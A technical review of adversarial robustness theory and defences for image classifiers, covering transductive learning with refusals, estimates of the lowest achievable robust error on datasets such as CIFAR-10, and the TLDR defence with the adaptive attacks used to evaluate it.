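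The guarantee needs only OPT(ε/2) = 0, a weaker condition than OPT(2ε/3) = 0. The learner always outputs a classifier, so soundness and completeness are no longer separate requirements. The learner doesn't need the test batch, and the guarantee still holds if the attacker submits one, as with any fixed classifier.

In the threshold example, half the budget is 0.75. A threshold between −0.25 and 0.25 is correct at every point less than 0.75 from −1 or 1. With any such threshold, the selective classifier answers correctly at −1 and 1 and refuses the altered input at 0.2. If the attacker moves the whole batch to 0, the classifier refuses every input. It makes no errors in either case, while Palumbo and colleagues' search finds no classifier.

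The vote's agnostic bound also carries over, with OPT(ε/2) in place of OPT(ε). The robust error with refusals at ε is therefore at most OPT(ε/2) plus terms that shrink with more data. This bound has no factor of two and applies to the classifier that the learner outputs.

The condition can hardly be weakened further. Suppose the two kinds of input are at most ε apart, and the attacker moves every A example onto the position of the B examples and leaves the B examples alone. The learner then receives identical inputs, half of them A examples and half B examples. Answering A is wrong for the B examples, answering B is wrong for the A examples, and refusing is wrong for the B examples because they are unaltered. So whatever the learner does, it errs on half of the batch on average, even though it can see the batch and may refuse. The gap between the two kinds of input must therefore be more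 than ε, and OPT(ε/2) = 0 requires no larger gap.

The next table lists the condition under which each learner is sure to output a classifier that meets its realisable bound.

| Learner | Uses the test batch | May refuse | Condition | Gap needed between labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier, 2026 | no | no | OPT(ε) = 0 | more than 2ε |
| Transductive, 2021 | yes | no | OPT(2ε) = 0 | more than 4ε |
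| Intermediate perturbation, 2024 | yes | yes | OPT(2ε) = 0 | more than 4ε |
| Half the budget, then refusal | no | yes | OPT(ε/2) = 0 | more than ε |

When Palumbo and colleagues published their theorem, the two-step argument already worked with the 2019 bound for fixed classifiers, but it needed a number of examples exponential in d. Their own theorem for refusal without a test batch also had an exponential dependence. The 2026 bounds remove this dependence without transduction.

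Under the intermediate-perturbation theorem, transduction still has two smaller advantages over the vote. Its bound has a better explicit constant, and it produces a single classifier from the class. With a vote, the rule for refusing also has to search for label changes in the combined vote. Neither method is practical as it stands, and neither bound is informative about a network with millions of weights.

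When the search around the attacked inputs succeeds, the resulting classifier labels the whole batch, nearly all of it correctly, whereas the half-budget classifier may refuse every input the attacker has changed.

Palumbo and colleagues propose that robustness near the clean inputs is enough and is easier to find. The half-budget argument specifies how near. If refusing altered inputs does no harm, a model that is robust within ε/2 of the clean inputs is enough, and a developer can train for that directly, without the test batch. For CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, ε/2 is 4/255.

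## Whether real data allow robust classifiers, and at what radius

The intermediate-perturbation theorem needs a classifier that is robust within 2ε/3 of the clean inputs, and the half-budget argument needs one robust within ε/2. Whether such classifiers exist depends on the data and the class of classifiers.

Palumbo and colleagues argue intuitively that, on typical data, a learner that can't find a model robust at the fully attacked inputs should still be more likely to find one that is robust nearer the clean inputs, where their theorem requires robustness. They leave open under what conditions this is true.

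Part of the intuition is certain, because OPT(r), the lowest robust error achievable at radius r, never falls as r grows. But it could stay the same. The intuition explains a defence's success only if two empirical claims hold: OPT(r) is much lower at small radii than at large ones, and training finds a classifier whose robust error is close to OPT(r).

The theorem needs a radius of 2ε/3, but the learner needs 2ε to be sure of finding a classifier. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the difference is large. OPT(0.6) is about 90%, because every digit can become the same grey square. But Mądry and colleagues' network scored 89.3% under attack at 0.3, so unless that attack missed many adversarial examples, OPT(0.2) for such networks is at most about 11%.

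### An example in which no radius is realisable

Suppose the inputs are numbers and two classes are equally common. Inputs from one class are normally distributed around −1 and inputs from the other around 1, both with standard deviation 0.4. The classifiers are thresholds, and an attacker can shift each input by up to ε = 0.5. The two distributions overlap, so every threshold misclassifies some inputs even without an attacker.

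The best threshold is 0 at every radius below 1. An input from the right-hand class fails if it lies below r, because the attacker can then push it past 0. The robust error is therefore

OPT(r) = Φ((r − 1)/0.4),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This gives 0.6% with no attacker, 3.0% at ε/2, 4.8% at 2ε/3, 10.6% at ε and 50% at 2ε.

With unlimited data, only the OPT terms of the agnostic bounds remain:

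| Learner | Bound | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier, 2026 | OPT(ε) | 10.6% |
| Transductive, 2021 | 2 · OPT(2ε) | 100% |
| Intermediate perturbation, 2024 | 2 · OPT(2ε/3) | 9.6% |
| Half the budget, then refusal | OPT(ε/2) | 3.0% |

The example fits the intuition well. The transductive bound is useless, while the bound at the intermediate perturbation is below 10%. (Without a classifier that is best for every placing of the intermediate points, the learner is sure only of the 100%.)

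Compared with a fixed classifier that always answers, however, the improvement is only one percentage point. The intermediate bound is twice OPT(2ε/3), so it is better than the fixed classifier's bound, OPT(ε), only if OPT(2ε/3) is less than half of OPT(ε). With a standard deviation of 0.6, OPT(ε) is 20.2% and OPT(2ε/3) is 13.3%, so the intermediate bound is worse, at 26.7%. The half-budget bound is 10.6% in this case, and it can never be worse than the fixed classifier's bound because it has no factor of two.

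The factor of two is also pessimistic in this example. With a standard deviation of 0.4, a classifier that has its threshold at 0 and refuses every input within ε/3 of that threshold errs on 4.8% of inputs.

### Data on which a smaller radius doesn't help

Suppose that four-fifths of the data form two groups, one for each label, that are very far apart. The remaining fifth consists of pairs of almost identical inputs with opposite labels, and each pair is far from all other inputs.

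A flexible enough classifier can tell the members of each pair apart, so OPT(0) is zero. But an attacker with even a tiny budget can move both members to the point halfway between them, where any classifier must misclassify one of them. OPT(r) therefore jumps to 10% and stays there until r is large enough to bring the two big groups together. The bound is 10% for a fixed classifier, 20% for the transductive learner, 20% at the intermediate perturbation and 10% for the half-budget method. A learner that misclassifies attacked inputs has the same error rate near the clean ones.

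This suggests that the intuition needs many inputs whose closest differently labelled input is between 4ε/3 and 4ε away, at least when nothing restricts the class of classifiers. Two inputs with different labels conflict at radius r if they are at most 2r apart. OPT(2ε/3) can be much lower than OPT(2ε) only if many inputs have conflicts at the larger radius but none at the smaller one. Differently labelled inputs closer than 4ε/3, like those in the pairs, conflict at both radii, and those more than 4ε apart don't conflict at either.

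### Distances between real images of different classes

For CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, those distances are 10.7/255 and 32/255. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images of different classes come in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs in nine broad classes). For each training image, they used an exact search to find the nearest training image of another class in the maximum norm.

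The table compares the smallest distance in each dataset with the gaps that perfect robustness requires. Yang and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 for MNIST, so the table has a separate row for the usual 0.3.

| Dataset | ε | Smallest distance between classes | Gap needed for OPT(ε) = 0 | Gap needed for OPT(2ε) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.737 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
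| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.062 | 0.124 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.062 | 0.124 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In every row, the images are far enough apart for some classifier to be robust to the full budget on all of them. At twice the budget, no classifier can do this for SVHN, or for MNIST with a budget of 0.3. For SVHN, very few images could be the cause, because realisability requires robustness on every image. A single close pair among the 73,257 images would make OPT(2ε) positive, though barely above zero.

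Yang and colleagues had to remove a few images to get these figures. SVHN contained one image twice with different labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet contained three such duplicates and two noisy images. Conflicting pairs therefore occur in real data, but they make up a tiny fraction of the images in these datasets.

The closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 0.212 (54/255) apart, well above 32/255, so no images in the dataset conflict at radius 2ε or 2ε/3. Some classifier therefore has zero robust error on these images at both radii. The smaller radius can help only because of photographs outside the dataset, the limits of the network, or the classifier that training finds.

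### A classifier for separated data

Yang and colleagues also prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever the classes are separated. Suppose that any two inputs that can occur are at least 2r apart if they belong to different classes. The classifier gives each point the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves an input by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and, because of the 2r separation, more than r from every other, so its label stays the same.

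The classifier compares an input's distances to the various classes. Each distance changes by no more than the input moves, so the function behind the labels is locally Lipschitz, meaning that its output can't change faster than a fixed rate near the data. An ordinary network's output can change much faster. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict on these datasets, and that the poor results come from the training methods.

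The construction needs the distance to every image that could occur in a class, which nobody can compute. To check that networks can also be robust, Yang and colleagues trained some on the test images as well as the training images. A large CIFAR-10 network then had a robust accuracy of 99.99% at a radius of 0.031, and an SVHN network had 99.90%. The same CIFAR-10 architecture, trained with the same objective on only the training images, had a robust accuracy of 41.75% on the test images under ten steps of PGD.

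So this class of networks contains one that is almost perfectly robust on all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images at the full budget. This is strong evidence that the networks are not too simple to be robust on those images at that budget. It is much weaker evidence about OPT(ε), which is an average over all photographs of this kind, because a network with many millions of weights can memorise 60,000 separated images.

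### Why distances in a sample don't settle OPT(r)

The classes in a training set can be far apart even if no classifier can predict the labels of new images. Suppose 50,000 images are noise, with each of their 3,072 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each image is labelled by a coin toss. The chance that two of them differ by no more than 0.9 in every number is 0.99 to the power 3,072, or about 4 in 10^14. The smallest distance between the two classes therefore almost certainly exceeds 0.9, more than four times the figure for CIFAR-10. A flexible enough classifier can be perfectly robust on all 50,000 images, but every classifier has an error rate of one half on new noise images, even without an attacker.

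Yang and colleagues found that classes of photographs came closer together when they assigned the labels at random. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was at least as large as the smallest distance between training images of different classes. On CIFAR-10, none of the 10,000 test images was closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. If the test images are a random sample, probably fewer than about 0.03% of new photographs would be closer than that.

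But the training set contains only 50,000 of the photographs that could occur. A picture of a cat might have no close neighbour among the dogs in the dataset but many among all possible pictures of dogs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect robustness for the whole distribution, but argue that close images from different classes must at least be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

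OPT(ε) also depends on the class of classifiers. Separation guarantees that some function is robust, but a small network may not be able to represent it, so OPT(ε) for small networks may be high even on perfectly separated data.

The same limits apply to a more refined use of distances. In 2019, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal used optimal transport to match conflicting examples, then counted the conflicts to derive a lower bound on the robust error of any two-class classifier. In the example with pairs, each pair is one conflict, so the bound is 10%. According to Yang and colleagues, the bound is zero for standard image datasets at the usual budgets, as it must be when no two images of different classes conflict.

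*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to any number of classes. It links groups of examples that no classifier can get right all at once, then uses these links to calculate the lowest robust error. The full calculation takes too much computation in practice, so the paper also bounds the answer using simpler versions of the problem. These bounds are exact for a finite dataset, and trained networks can be compared with them. Even if the bound is zero on the sample, OPT(r) over all photographs could still be substantial.

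### Proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable

Several theorems that seem to rule out robust classifiers rely on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. If points are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all of them lie close to any region that covers even 1% of it. If a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere, an attacker can therefore turn almost any input into an error with a small change. Gilmer and others proved such a result for spheres in 2018, and later papers extended it to other spaces and to images from certain generative models.

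All of these theorems assume something about how the data are spread. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, examine one for the sphere in n dimensions. It guarantees that the share of a class open to attack is at least

1 − α · β · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

where α is the highest density the class reaches anywhere and β is a constant that depends on the dimension. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponential is about 1 in 5 million. If the data are spread fairly evenly, almost every input is vulnerable. But if the density somewhere is many millions of times that of an even spread, the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out.

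Such densities are easy to reach in 3,072 dimensions, because data that vary in only a few directions fill a tiny fraction of the space. Pal and colleagues give an example in which one class is concentrated around a single point on a sphere and the other covers the sphere outside a small cap containing that point. A flat cut near the edge of the cap separates the two classes robustly.

They also prove that some crowding of this kind is necessary. If a classifier has a robust error of at most δ at a Euclidean radius of ε, then at least one class must have all but a share δ of its data in a region with a volume of at most

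C · exp(−nε),

where C is the volume of everything that the classifier assigns to that class. The reason is that a robustly classified input must lie at least ε inside its class's region. In many dimensions almost all of a region's volume is close to its surface. For example, a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions loses all but about 4 parts in 10^14 of its volume if its radius shrinks by 0.01. So the data that a classifier handles robustly have to fit into what little remains.

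Crowding alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes may crowd into the same small region. Pal and colleagues show that one exists if each class has its own small region and few inputs of other classes fall within 2ε of it. This condition is roughly a probabilistic version of separation that allows a few exceptions. They don't show that photographs meet it, but they infer that natural images are probably crowded in this way from the fact that people classify them robustly. The proof shows only that a robust classifier exists, so finding one may still be computationally hard.

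### Measuring the lowest possible error

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested how much concentration of measure can explain the vulnerability of real networks. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of clean images. An attacker succeeds on every image within ε of the region where it errs, so the robust error depends on the shape of that region. Mahloujifar and colleagues looked for regions that contain about that share of images and gain as few others as possible when expanded by ε. If every such region gained many images, no classifier with that clean error could be robust.

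For the maximum norm, they grouped the images in the densest parts of the dataset into clusters, drew a box around each cluster and treated everything outside the boxes as the region of error. They chose the number of boxes by how the region behaved on test images. The regions they found expanded as follows:

| Dataset | Allowed change | Test images in the region | Test images in the expanded region |
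|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 6.1% | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.3% | 28.8% |

Concentration of measure therefore doesn't force a classifier with 6% clean error on CIFAR-10 to have a robust error above about 18%. Mądry and colleagues' network had a higher clean error, so Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated the search with a region of matching size. That region expanded to 29.2%, while attacks on the network succeeded 53.0% of the time. On MNIST the figures were much closer, at 8.3% and 10.7%. CIFAR-10 networks have since improved, and the best one in RobustBench's catalogue in July 2026 has a clean error of 6.4% and a robust error of 24.7%, not far above the 18.1% in the table.

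These figures show how the lowest error might change with the radius, though they are only rough estimates of OPT(r). A better search might find regions that expand less. The estimates also allow any classifier that makes the required share of clean errors, and there may be no network that errs on exactly these regions. Mahloujifar and colleagues also count an error when the classifier disagrees with the true label of the altered image, which matches the usual definition only if small changes never alter the true label.

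If we take the estimates at face value, the lowest error on CIFAR-10 is 13.7% at ε/2, 18.1% at ε and 28.8% at 2ε. At 2ε/3 it should be between 13.7% and 18.1%. The transductive bound is then 58%, and the bound at 2ε/3 is between 27% and 36%. The smaller radius is easier, as expected, but the error doesn't halve between ε and 2ε/3. The bound for a fixed classifier (18.1%) and the half-budget bound (13.7%) are both lower than the bound at 2ε/3.

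### Ceilings based on uncertain labels

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives a less optimistic estimate. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier can reach on clean inputs. It is above zero if the same input can have different labels, as with a blurred picture of an animal's back that could be a cat's or a dog's. Zhang and Sun argue that requiring robustness raises the minimum error, because each input's label has to hold throughout the ball around it, where it may clash with the labels of other inputs.

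To calculate a ceiling on robust accuracy, they estimate how densely each class fills the space of images and then average this density over the attacker's ball. Where the averaged densities of different classes overlap, some errors are unavoidable. The method gives sensible results on simple artificial data. For two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, the ceiling is 85.7%, and a network trained for provable robustness reaches 84.2%.

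For CIFAR-10, they calculate a ceiling of 67.49% at a budget of 2/255 and find that it falls as the budget grows. The best provable result they cite, 62.84%, is below the ceiling. But in the same year, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, four times the budget. This doesn't strictly refute the ceiling, because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. For both figures to be right, however, AutoAttack would have to miss a successful change on at least 6.5% of the test images, and on almost 8% for the current best network, which has 75.28% accuracy.

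The ceiling is the more doubtful of the two, because 50,000 images are far too few to estimate a density reliably in 3,072 dimensions. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on each image and adds the bumps together. The closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes differ by 54/255 in at least one of their 3,072 numbers, so smearing each image by 2/255 doesn't make any classes overlap. The overlap must come from the bumps, and whoever makes the estimate chooses how wide they are. In two dimensions, where data are plentiful, this choice matters much less.

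Zhang and Sun argue that some uncertainty about labels is inevitable even if the images in a dataset are far apart, because taking and compressing a photograph loses information. Their follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), points out that when people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, their answers were uncertain for more than a third of them. If the correct label is whatever a person would say, OPT(r) is therefore unlikely to be exactly zero at any radius. The effect on error is smaller than that fraction suggests, because if nine people in ten call an image a cat, a classifier that answers "cat" disagrees with only one in ten. Zhang and Sun's estimates of the Bayes error for CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images lie between 3.1% and 5.2%.

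The follow-up also considers a weaker requirement that lets a classifier be wrong on a small share of the ball around each input. The ceiling rises as the permitted share grows. For the best classifier under this requirement, every input that meets it is also fully robust within some smaller ball. This fits the idea that robustness is easier close to the clean inputs. But meeting the weaker requirement gives little protection at the full budget, because an attacker will look for the points where the classifier is wrong.

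### Attacked images that people would relabel

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the limit on robust accuracy in two ways. They trained networks of up to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% when extrapolated to unlimited network size and data. The researchers also tested people on attacked images that had fooled their best network, and again estimated a limit near 90%.

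The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but neither is precise. The human study was small, and the extrapolation goes far beyond the data. According to the same curves, current methods would need around 10^30 arithmetic operations to reach human performance, while the paper's best network took somewhat more than 10^21.

People may also do worse on these images than on most altered images. The attack searched for changes to fool a robust network, and earlier work by Gaziv and others found that such changes fool people more often than changes aimed at an ordinary network do. A robust network responds to the features that people see, so an attack on it tends to produce a picture that looks more like another class.

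The human study also shows why the distances between images in the dataset are misleading. No two CIFAR-10 images of different classes are within 54/255 of each other, but perhaps one horse in ten has an image within 8/255 of it that people wouldn't call a horse. The space between the classes contains many images that could pass for members of another class but aren't among the dataset's 60,000.

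OPT(8/255) could still be below 10%. A classifier that gives the altered horses their benchmark label makes extra errors only on real photographs of other classes that lie within 8/255 of a horse, and such photographs may be rare. The classifier's labels for the altered horses are scored as correct, even though people would reject some of them. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the attack should be redefined to allow only images that still fit their labels.

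This is also a reason to expect robustness to be easier at a smaller radius. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can't change an image of a horse as much, so fewer of the altered images should be ambiguous. But the estimate of one in ten is for the full budget, and how quickly it falls at smaller budgets is unknown.

### What trained networks do with the space around the data

The rest of the intuition is that training finds the robust classifiers that the data allow. Salvatore and colleagues compared the images that belong to a class with the images that a network assigns to it. For each CIFAR-10 class, they generated images by starting from random noise and changing it step by step until a network gave it that label with more than 90% confidence. They then estimated in how many directions these images vary.

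Natural images of a class vary in roughly 10 to 20 directions, depending on the measure, while the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to the class vary in about 3,060 of 3,072. For larger photographs from ImageNet, the figures are about 20 for natural images and over 130,000 of 150,528 for a standard network. The low figures for natural images fit Pal and colleagues' condition that the data are concentrated in a small part of the space.

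Salvatore and colleagues propose that this causes adversarial examples, since a region that extends in almost every direction passes close to every image. In a simplified model in which each class's region is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the number of dimensions rises to 3,072. The model accounts for the direction of the effect better than its size, because a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the usual budget allows changes of length at most 1.7.

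Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy. Part of this relationship may come from how Salvatore and colleagues collected the images. If a network is easy to fool, a small change to random noise is enough to make it confident, so the resulting images remain nearly as varied as the original noise. High dimension may therefore be as much a result of vulnerability as a cause of it. Even the most robust networks assigned each label to a far more varied set of images than people would, so training appears to achieve much less robustness than the data allow.

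It does find more robust models at smaller radii, but the gain is too small to make up for the factor of two in the agnostic theorem. When Palumbo and colleagues halved the radius from 8/255 to 4/255 for their networks without the option to refuse, robust error fell by less than a third in every case. The step from ε to 2ε/3 is smaller still, so for networks like these, twice the error at 2ε/3 would be well above the error at ε.

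## The defence built from the theorem, and its results

The learner in the intermediate-perturbation theorem needs a classifier that makes no robust mistake on the training examples and never changes its label near a test input. Nobody knows how to train such a network for photographs, so Palumbo and colleagues built TLDR ("transductive learning defense with rejection"), which trains a network to nearly meet both requirements and rejects inputs where the network's label is unstable.

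### How the defence works

For every new batch of test inputs, TLDR goes through four steps:

1. Start a new network with random weights.
2. For the first half of training, train it adversarially on the labelled training examples alone.
3. For the second half, add a penalty for labels that change within ε of a received test input.
4. With the finished network, refuse every test input for which PGD finds a different label within ε/4, and label the rest.

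In the second half, training tries to minimise

(1/n) Σ [ℓ(x, y) + max ℓ(x′, y)] + (λ/m) Σ max ℓ(z′, h(z)).

The first sum runs over the n labelled training examples (x, y), and x′ can be any point in U(x). The second runs over the m test inputs z as received, and z′ can be any point in U(z). The network currently labels z as h(z). The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the label in question. It is about 0.1 when p is 90% and 2.3 when p is 10%.

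The first sum rewards correct labels on and around the training examples. The second rewards a constant label around each test input, whether or not that label is right. The second sum's weight, λ, is zero during the first half of training and 0.176 afterwards. Because both sums are averages, a single test image's influence depends on the batch size. With 50,000 training images and a batch of 10,000 test images, the worst case around one test image counts 0.88 times as much as the worst case around one training image.

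The penalty on test inputs can do harm because the network supplies their labels itself. If it currently labels an altered horse "deer", the penalty trains it to answer "deer" for every picture within 8/255 of that one, including the unaltered horse. This is a reason for the warm start, which is what Palumbo and colleagues call the first half of training. The penalty begins after it, when more of the network's labels are right.

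They tested the warm start on artificial data with 100 classes and only ten examples per class. Robust accuracy was 15.3% with the penalty applied from the start, 17.7% with it applied from halfway and 17.1% without it. These differences are small, and the defence did badly in all three cases. With the penalty applied from the start, it refused 81.3% of the inputs. Only 15.3% of inputs counted as successes, so at least 66% must have been unaltered inputs that it refused. The class centres were 3 units apart and the budget was 2. If the classes were tightly clustered, a perfectly robust classifier existed at 2ε/3 but not at ε, so the theorem should help most on data like these. Ten examples per class may have been too few.

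TLDR draws its random numbers after the attacker has submitted the batch. These numbers determine the network's starting weights and the starting points of the attacks used in training. An attacker who knows the code and the data can train a similar network, but not the same one.

Palumbo and colleagues used LeNet, a small network, for MNIST. For CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-20, also small, and the much larger WideResNet-28-10. In the main experiments, they trained for 40 passes over the data. The rejection radius of ε/4 is 0.075 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

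### Departures from the theorem

| | The theorem's learner | TLDR |
|---|---|---|
| What it minimises | Number of robust errors, which must be zero | Average cross-entropy |
| Worst case around an input | Exact | Whatever PGD finds |
| Output | The set of all acceptable classifiers | One trained network |
| Number of labels | Two | Ten or a hundred |
| Rejection radius | ε/3 | ε/4 |
| Radius around training examples | ε/3 | ε |

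Some of these changes matter little. The theorem's bound covers every classifier in the set, so it holds for whichever one the learner chooses. The larger radius around the training examples only makes the task stricter. The geometric part of the proof works for any number of labels, though counting the possible labellings would require a substitute for the VC dimension, which is defined for two labels.

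The proof also works with the smaller rejection radius, ε/4, after a small change. The intermediate point now lies three-eighths of the way from the clean input to the attacked one, and the label must be constant within 3ε/8 of it. That ball still contains the clean input and still touches the ball of radius ε/4 around the attacked input, so the same argument applies. The condition becomes OPT(3ε/4) = 0 instead of OPT(2ε/3) = 0. Palumbo and colleagues chose ε/4 because it worked best for fixed classifiers with refusals, and TLDR's score hardly depends on the choice.

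Cross-entropy could also replace the count of errors, because a low loss limits how many errors there can be. When a network mislabels an input, it gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that input is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average worst-case loss of 0.069 on the training examples would therefore prove that the robust training error is at most 10%. But PGD may not find the true worst case, and then the measured loss would be too low to establish this bound.

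The main problem is that the trained network doesn't meet the theorem's requirements. TLDR refuses only when it has found a label change within ε/4 of a test input, and the theorem's learner allows none within ε, so each refusal is evidence that the requirements aren't met. On CIFAR-10 the ResNet-20 version refused 20.8% of the batch. The theorem's bound therefore doesn't apply to this network. The agnostic version doesn't either, since nothing shows that the network is the best in its class for the unknown intermediate points.

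The intermediate point does not appear in the algorithm. TLDR's training is a softened form of Montasser and colleagues' 2021 transductive learner, with the same radius ε around training and test inputs. The refusals come from Tramèr's construction.

### How to attack a defence that retrains

A standard attack such as AutoAttack needs a finished network, and TLDR's network doesn't exist until the attacker has submitted the batch. A tester can train a stand-in, attack that, and pass the altered images to the defence. But images that fool one network often don't fool another, so the defence may look stronger than it is.

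Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, showed how large this error can be. They tested DENT, a defence that slightly adjusts a trained network on each batch to make its answers more confident. Under AutoAttack, DENT seemed to raise one network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.0% to 78.8%, but under attacks adapted to the defence, the figure was 59.3%.

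Their own method, the greedy model space attack (GMSA), simulates the defence over several rounds:

1. Train a network as the defence would, using the clean batch.
2. Alter every image in the batch, within the budget, so as to fool all the networks trained so far.
3. Train another network on the altered batch and record how many mistakes it makes there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then submit the altered batch that caused the most mistakes.

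Attacking all the earlier networks together is important because if the attacker targets only the latest one, the next network trains on the new batch and may no longer be vulnerable to it. Chen and colleagues tried both approaches on DANN, a method that trains a network to represent training and test images in similar ways. On MNIST, its robust accuracy was 96.8% when the attacker targeted only the latest network, but 6.2% when the attack targeted all of them.

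GMSA ignores refusals, so Palumbo and colleagues changed what it maximises in step 2. For an altered image z with true label y, their attack tries to increase

ℓ(z, y) + λ′ · ‖z − p(z)‖.

Here p(z) is the point within the rejection radius of z where the network's two most likely labels are closest to equally likely. If the decision boundary passes within that radius, p(z) lies on the boundary and the defence rejects z. Increasing the distance between z and p(z) moves the image away from the boundary until the defence accepts it. The weight λ′ is 1, and the results barely depend on it. While the network still labels the image correctly, the attack leaves out the distance term, because that term would keep the image on the correct side of the boundary.

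The attacker can also gain by leaving an image alone, because refusing an unaltered image is an error. For each image, the attack counts how many of the earlier networks fail on the altered version and how many fail on the original, and submits the original if more networks fail on it.

Palumbo and colleagues ran ten rounds of this attack and compared it with simpler attacks. The table gives TLDR's robust accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 results use ResNet-20.

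| Attack | Simulates retraining over several rounds | Tries to avoid refusal | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | no | no | 99.1% | 79.4% |
| PGD, adapted | no | yes | 98.8% | 78.1% |
| AutoAttack | no | no | 98.9% | 75.6% |
| GMSA | yes | no | 98.8% | 85.3% |
| GMSA, adapted | yes | yes | 97.2% | 73.9% |

AutoAttack overestimates TLDR's robustness by 1.7 percentage points on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, an attack that simulates the retraining but doesn't account for refusals is weaker than plain PGD, perhaps because it leaves many images close to the boundary, where the defence refuses them.

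A gap of 1.7 points is very small for this kind of defence. For DANN on CIFAR-10, the gap was 61.1 points, with 66.6% under AutoAttack and 5.5% under GMSA. Either TLDR has fewer weaknesses for an adapted attack to exploit, or this attack is further from the best possible one. The second explanation is a real possibility because GMSA simplifies the attacker's problem. An ideal attacker would calculate how each change to the batch affects the network that the defence then trains, and would look for images that make it learn wrong labels. That calculation is impractical for a complete training run, so GMSA treats the networks it has already trained as fixed targets.

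Palumbo and colleagues used the binarization test to check their attack on a fixed network, but not the simulated retraining. The test modifies a classifier so that a successful change to the input is certain to exist, then measures how often the attack finds one. The pass mark is 95%. Their attack scored between 93.5% and 95.3% on MNIST and about 97% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing found a successful change about 82% of the time.

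Palumbo and colleagues have published their code, but no outside group appears to have published a replication of TLDR, a stronger attack on it or a direct successor. Outside testers often find weaknesses that a defence's developers miss. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examined an unrelated defence on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack succeeded at most 52% of the time and an attack designed for the defence succeeded more than 85% of the time. The paper also warns that adapted attacks can contain bugs, and recommends saving the altered images and scoring them with a separate program.

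### Results

The next table gives the scores from Palumbo and colleagues' main comparison, at the usual budgets, with the share of inputs refused in brackets.

| Defence | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | AutoAttack | 89.7% | 44.8% |
| Adversarial training with refusals | PGD, adapted | 96.8% (85.2%) | 63.4% (38.4%) |
| RMC | GMSA | 58.8% | 39.6% |
| DANN | GMSA | 6.2% | 5.5% |
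| TADV | GMSA | 94.3% | 54.1% |
| URejectron | GMSA, adapted | 72.1% (27.4%) | 14.5% (0%) |
| TLDR | GMSA, adapted | 97.2% (12.6%) | 73.9% (20.8%) |

RMC retrains the network for each test input, using the training images most similar to that input. On CIFAR-10, this reduced robust accuracy below the 44.3% of the adversarially trained network it started from.

TADV adversarially trains a new network for every batch, with fresh random numbers, and doesn't use the test images in training. Chen and colleagues were surprised that this alone raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.3% to 54.1%. An earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021), had taken a more complicated approach, combining adversarial training with a method like DANN, and raised robust accuracy from 41.1% to 53.5%.

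URejectron is a practical version of Rejectron. It trains a second network to tell training images from test images, and refuses any image that network classifies as a test image. On CIFAR-10 it did best at a setting where it refused nothing, and at other settings its robust accuracy was close to zero. On photographs of road signs, Chen and colleagues found that it accepted some barely altered images that fooled the classifier, but refused harmless images that were slightly brighter than usual.

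The comparison between defences is only approximate. The scores for RMC, DANN and TADV come from Chen and colleagues, who used different networks and training schedules. According to the preprint by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), RMC used a ResNet-32 and DANN a ResNet-18. TADV used a ResNet-20, like TLDR, but trained for 110 passes over the data instead of 40. RMC's score comes from only 1,000 test images. Each score is an upper bound from a different attack, so some may be closer to the true value than others.

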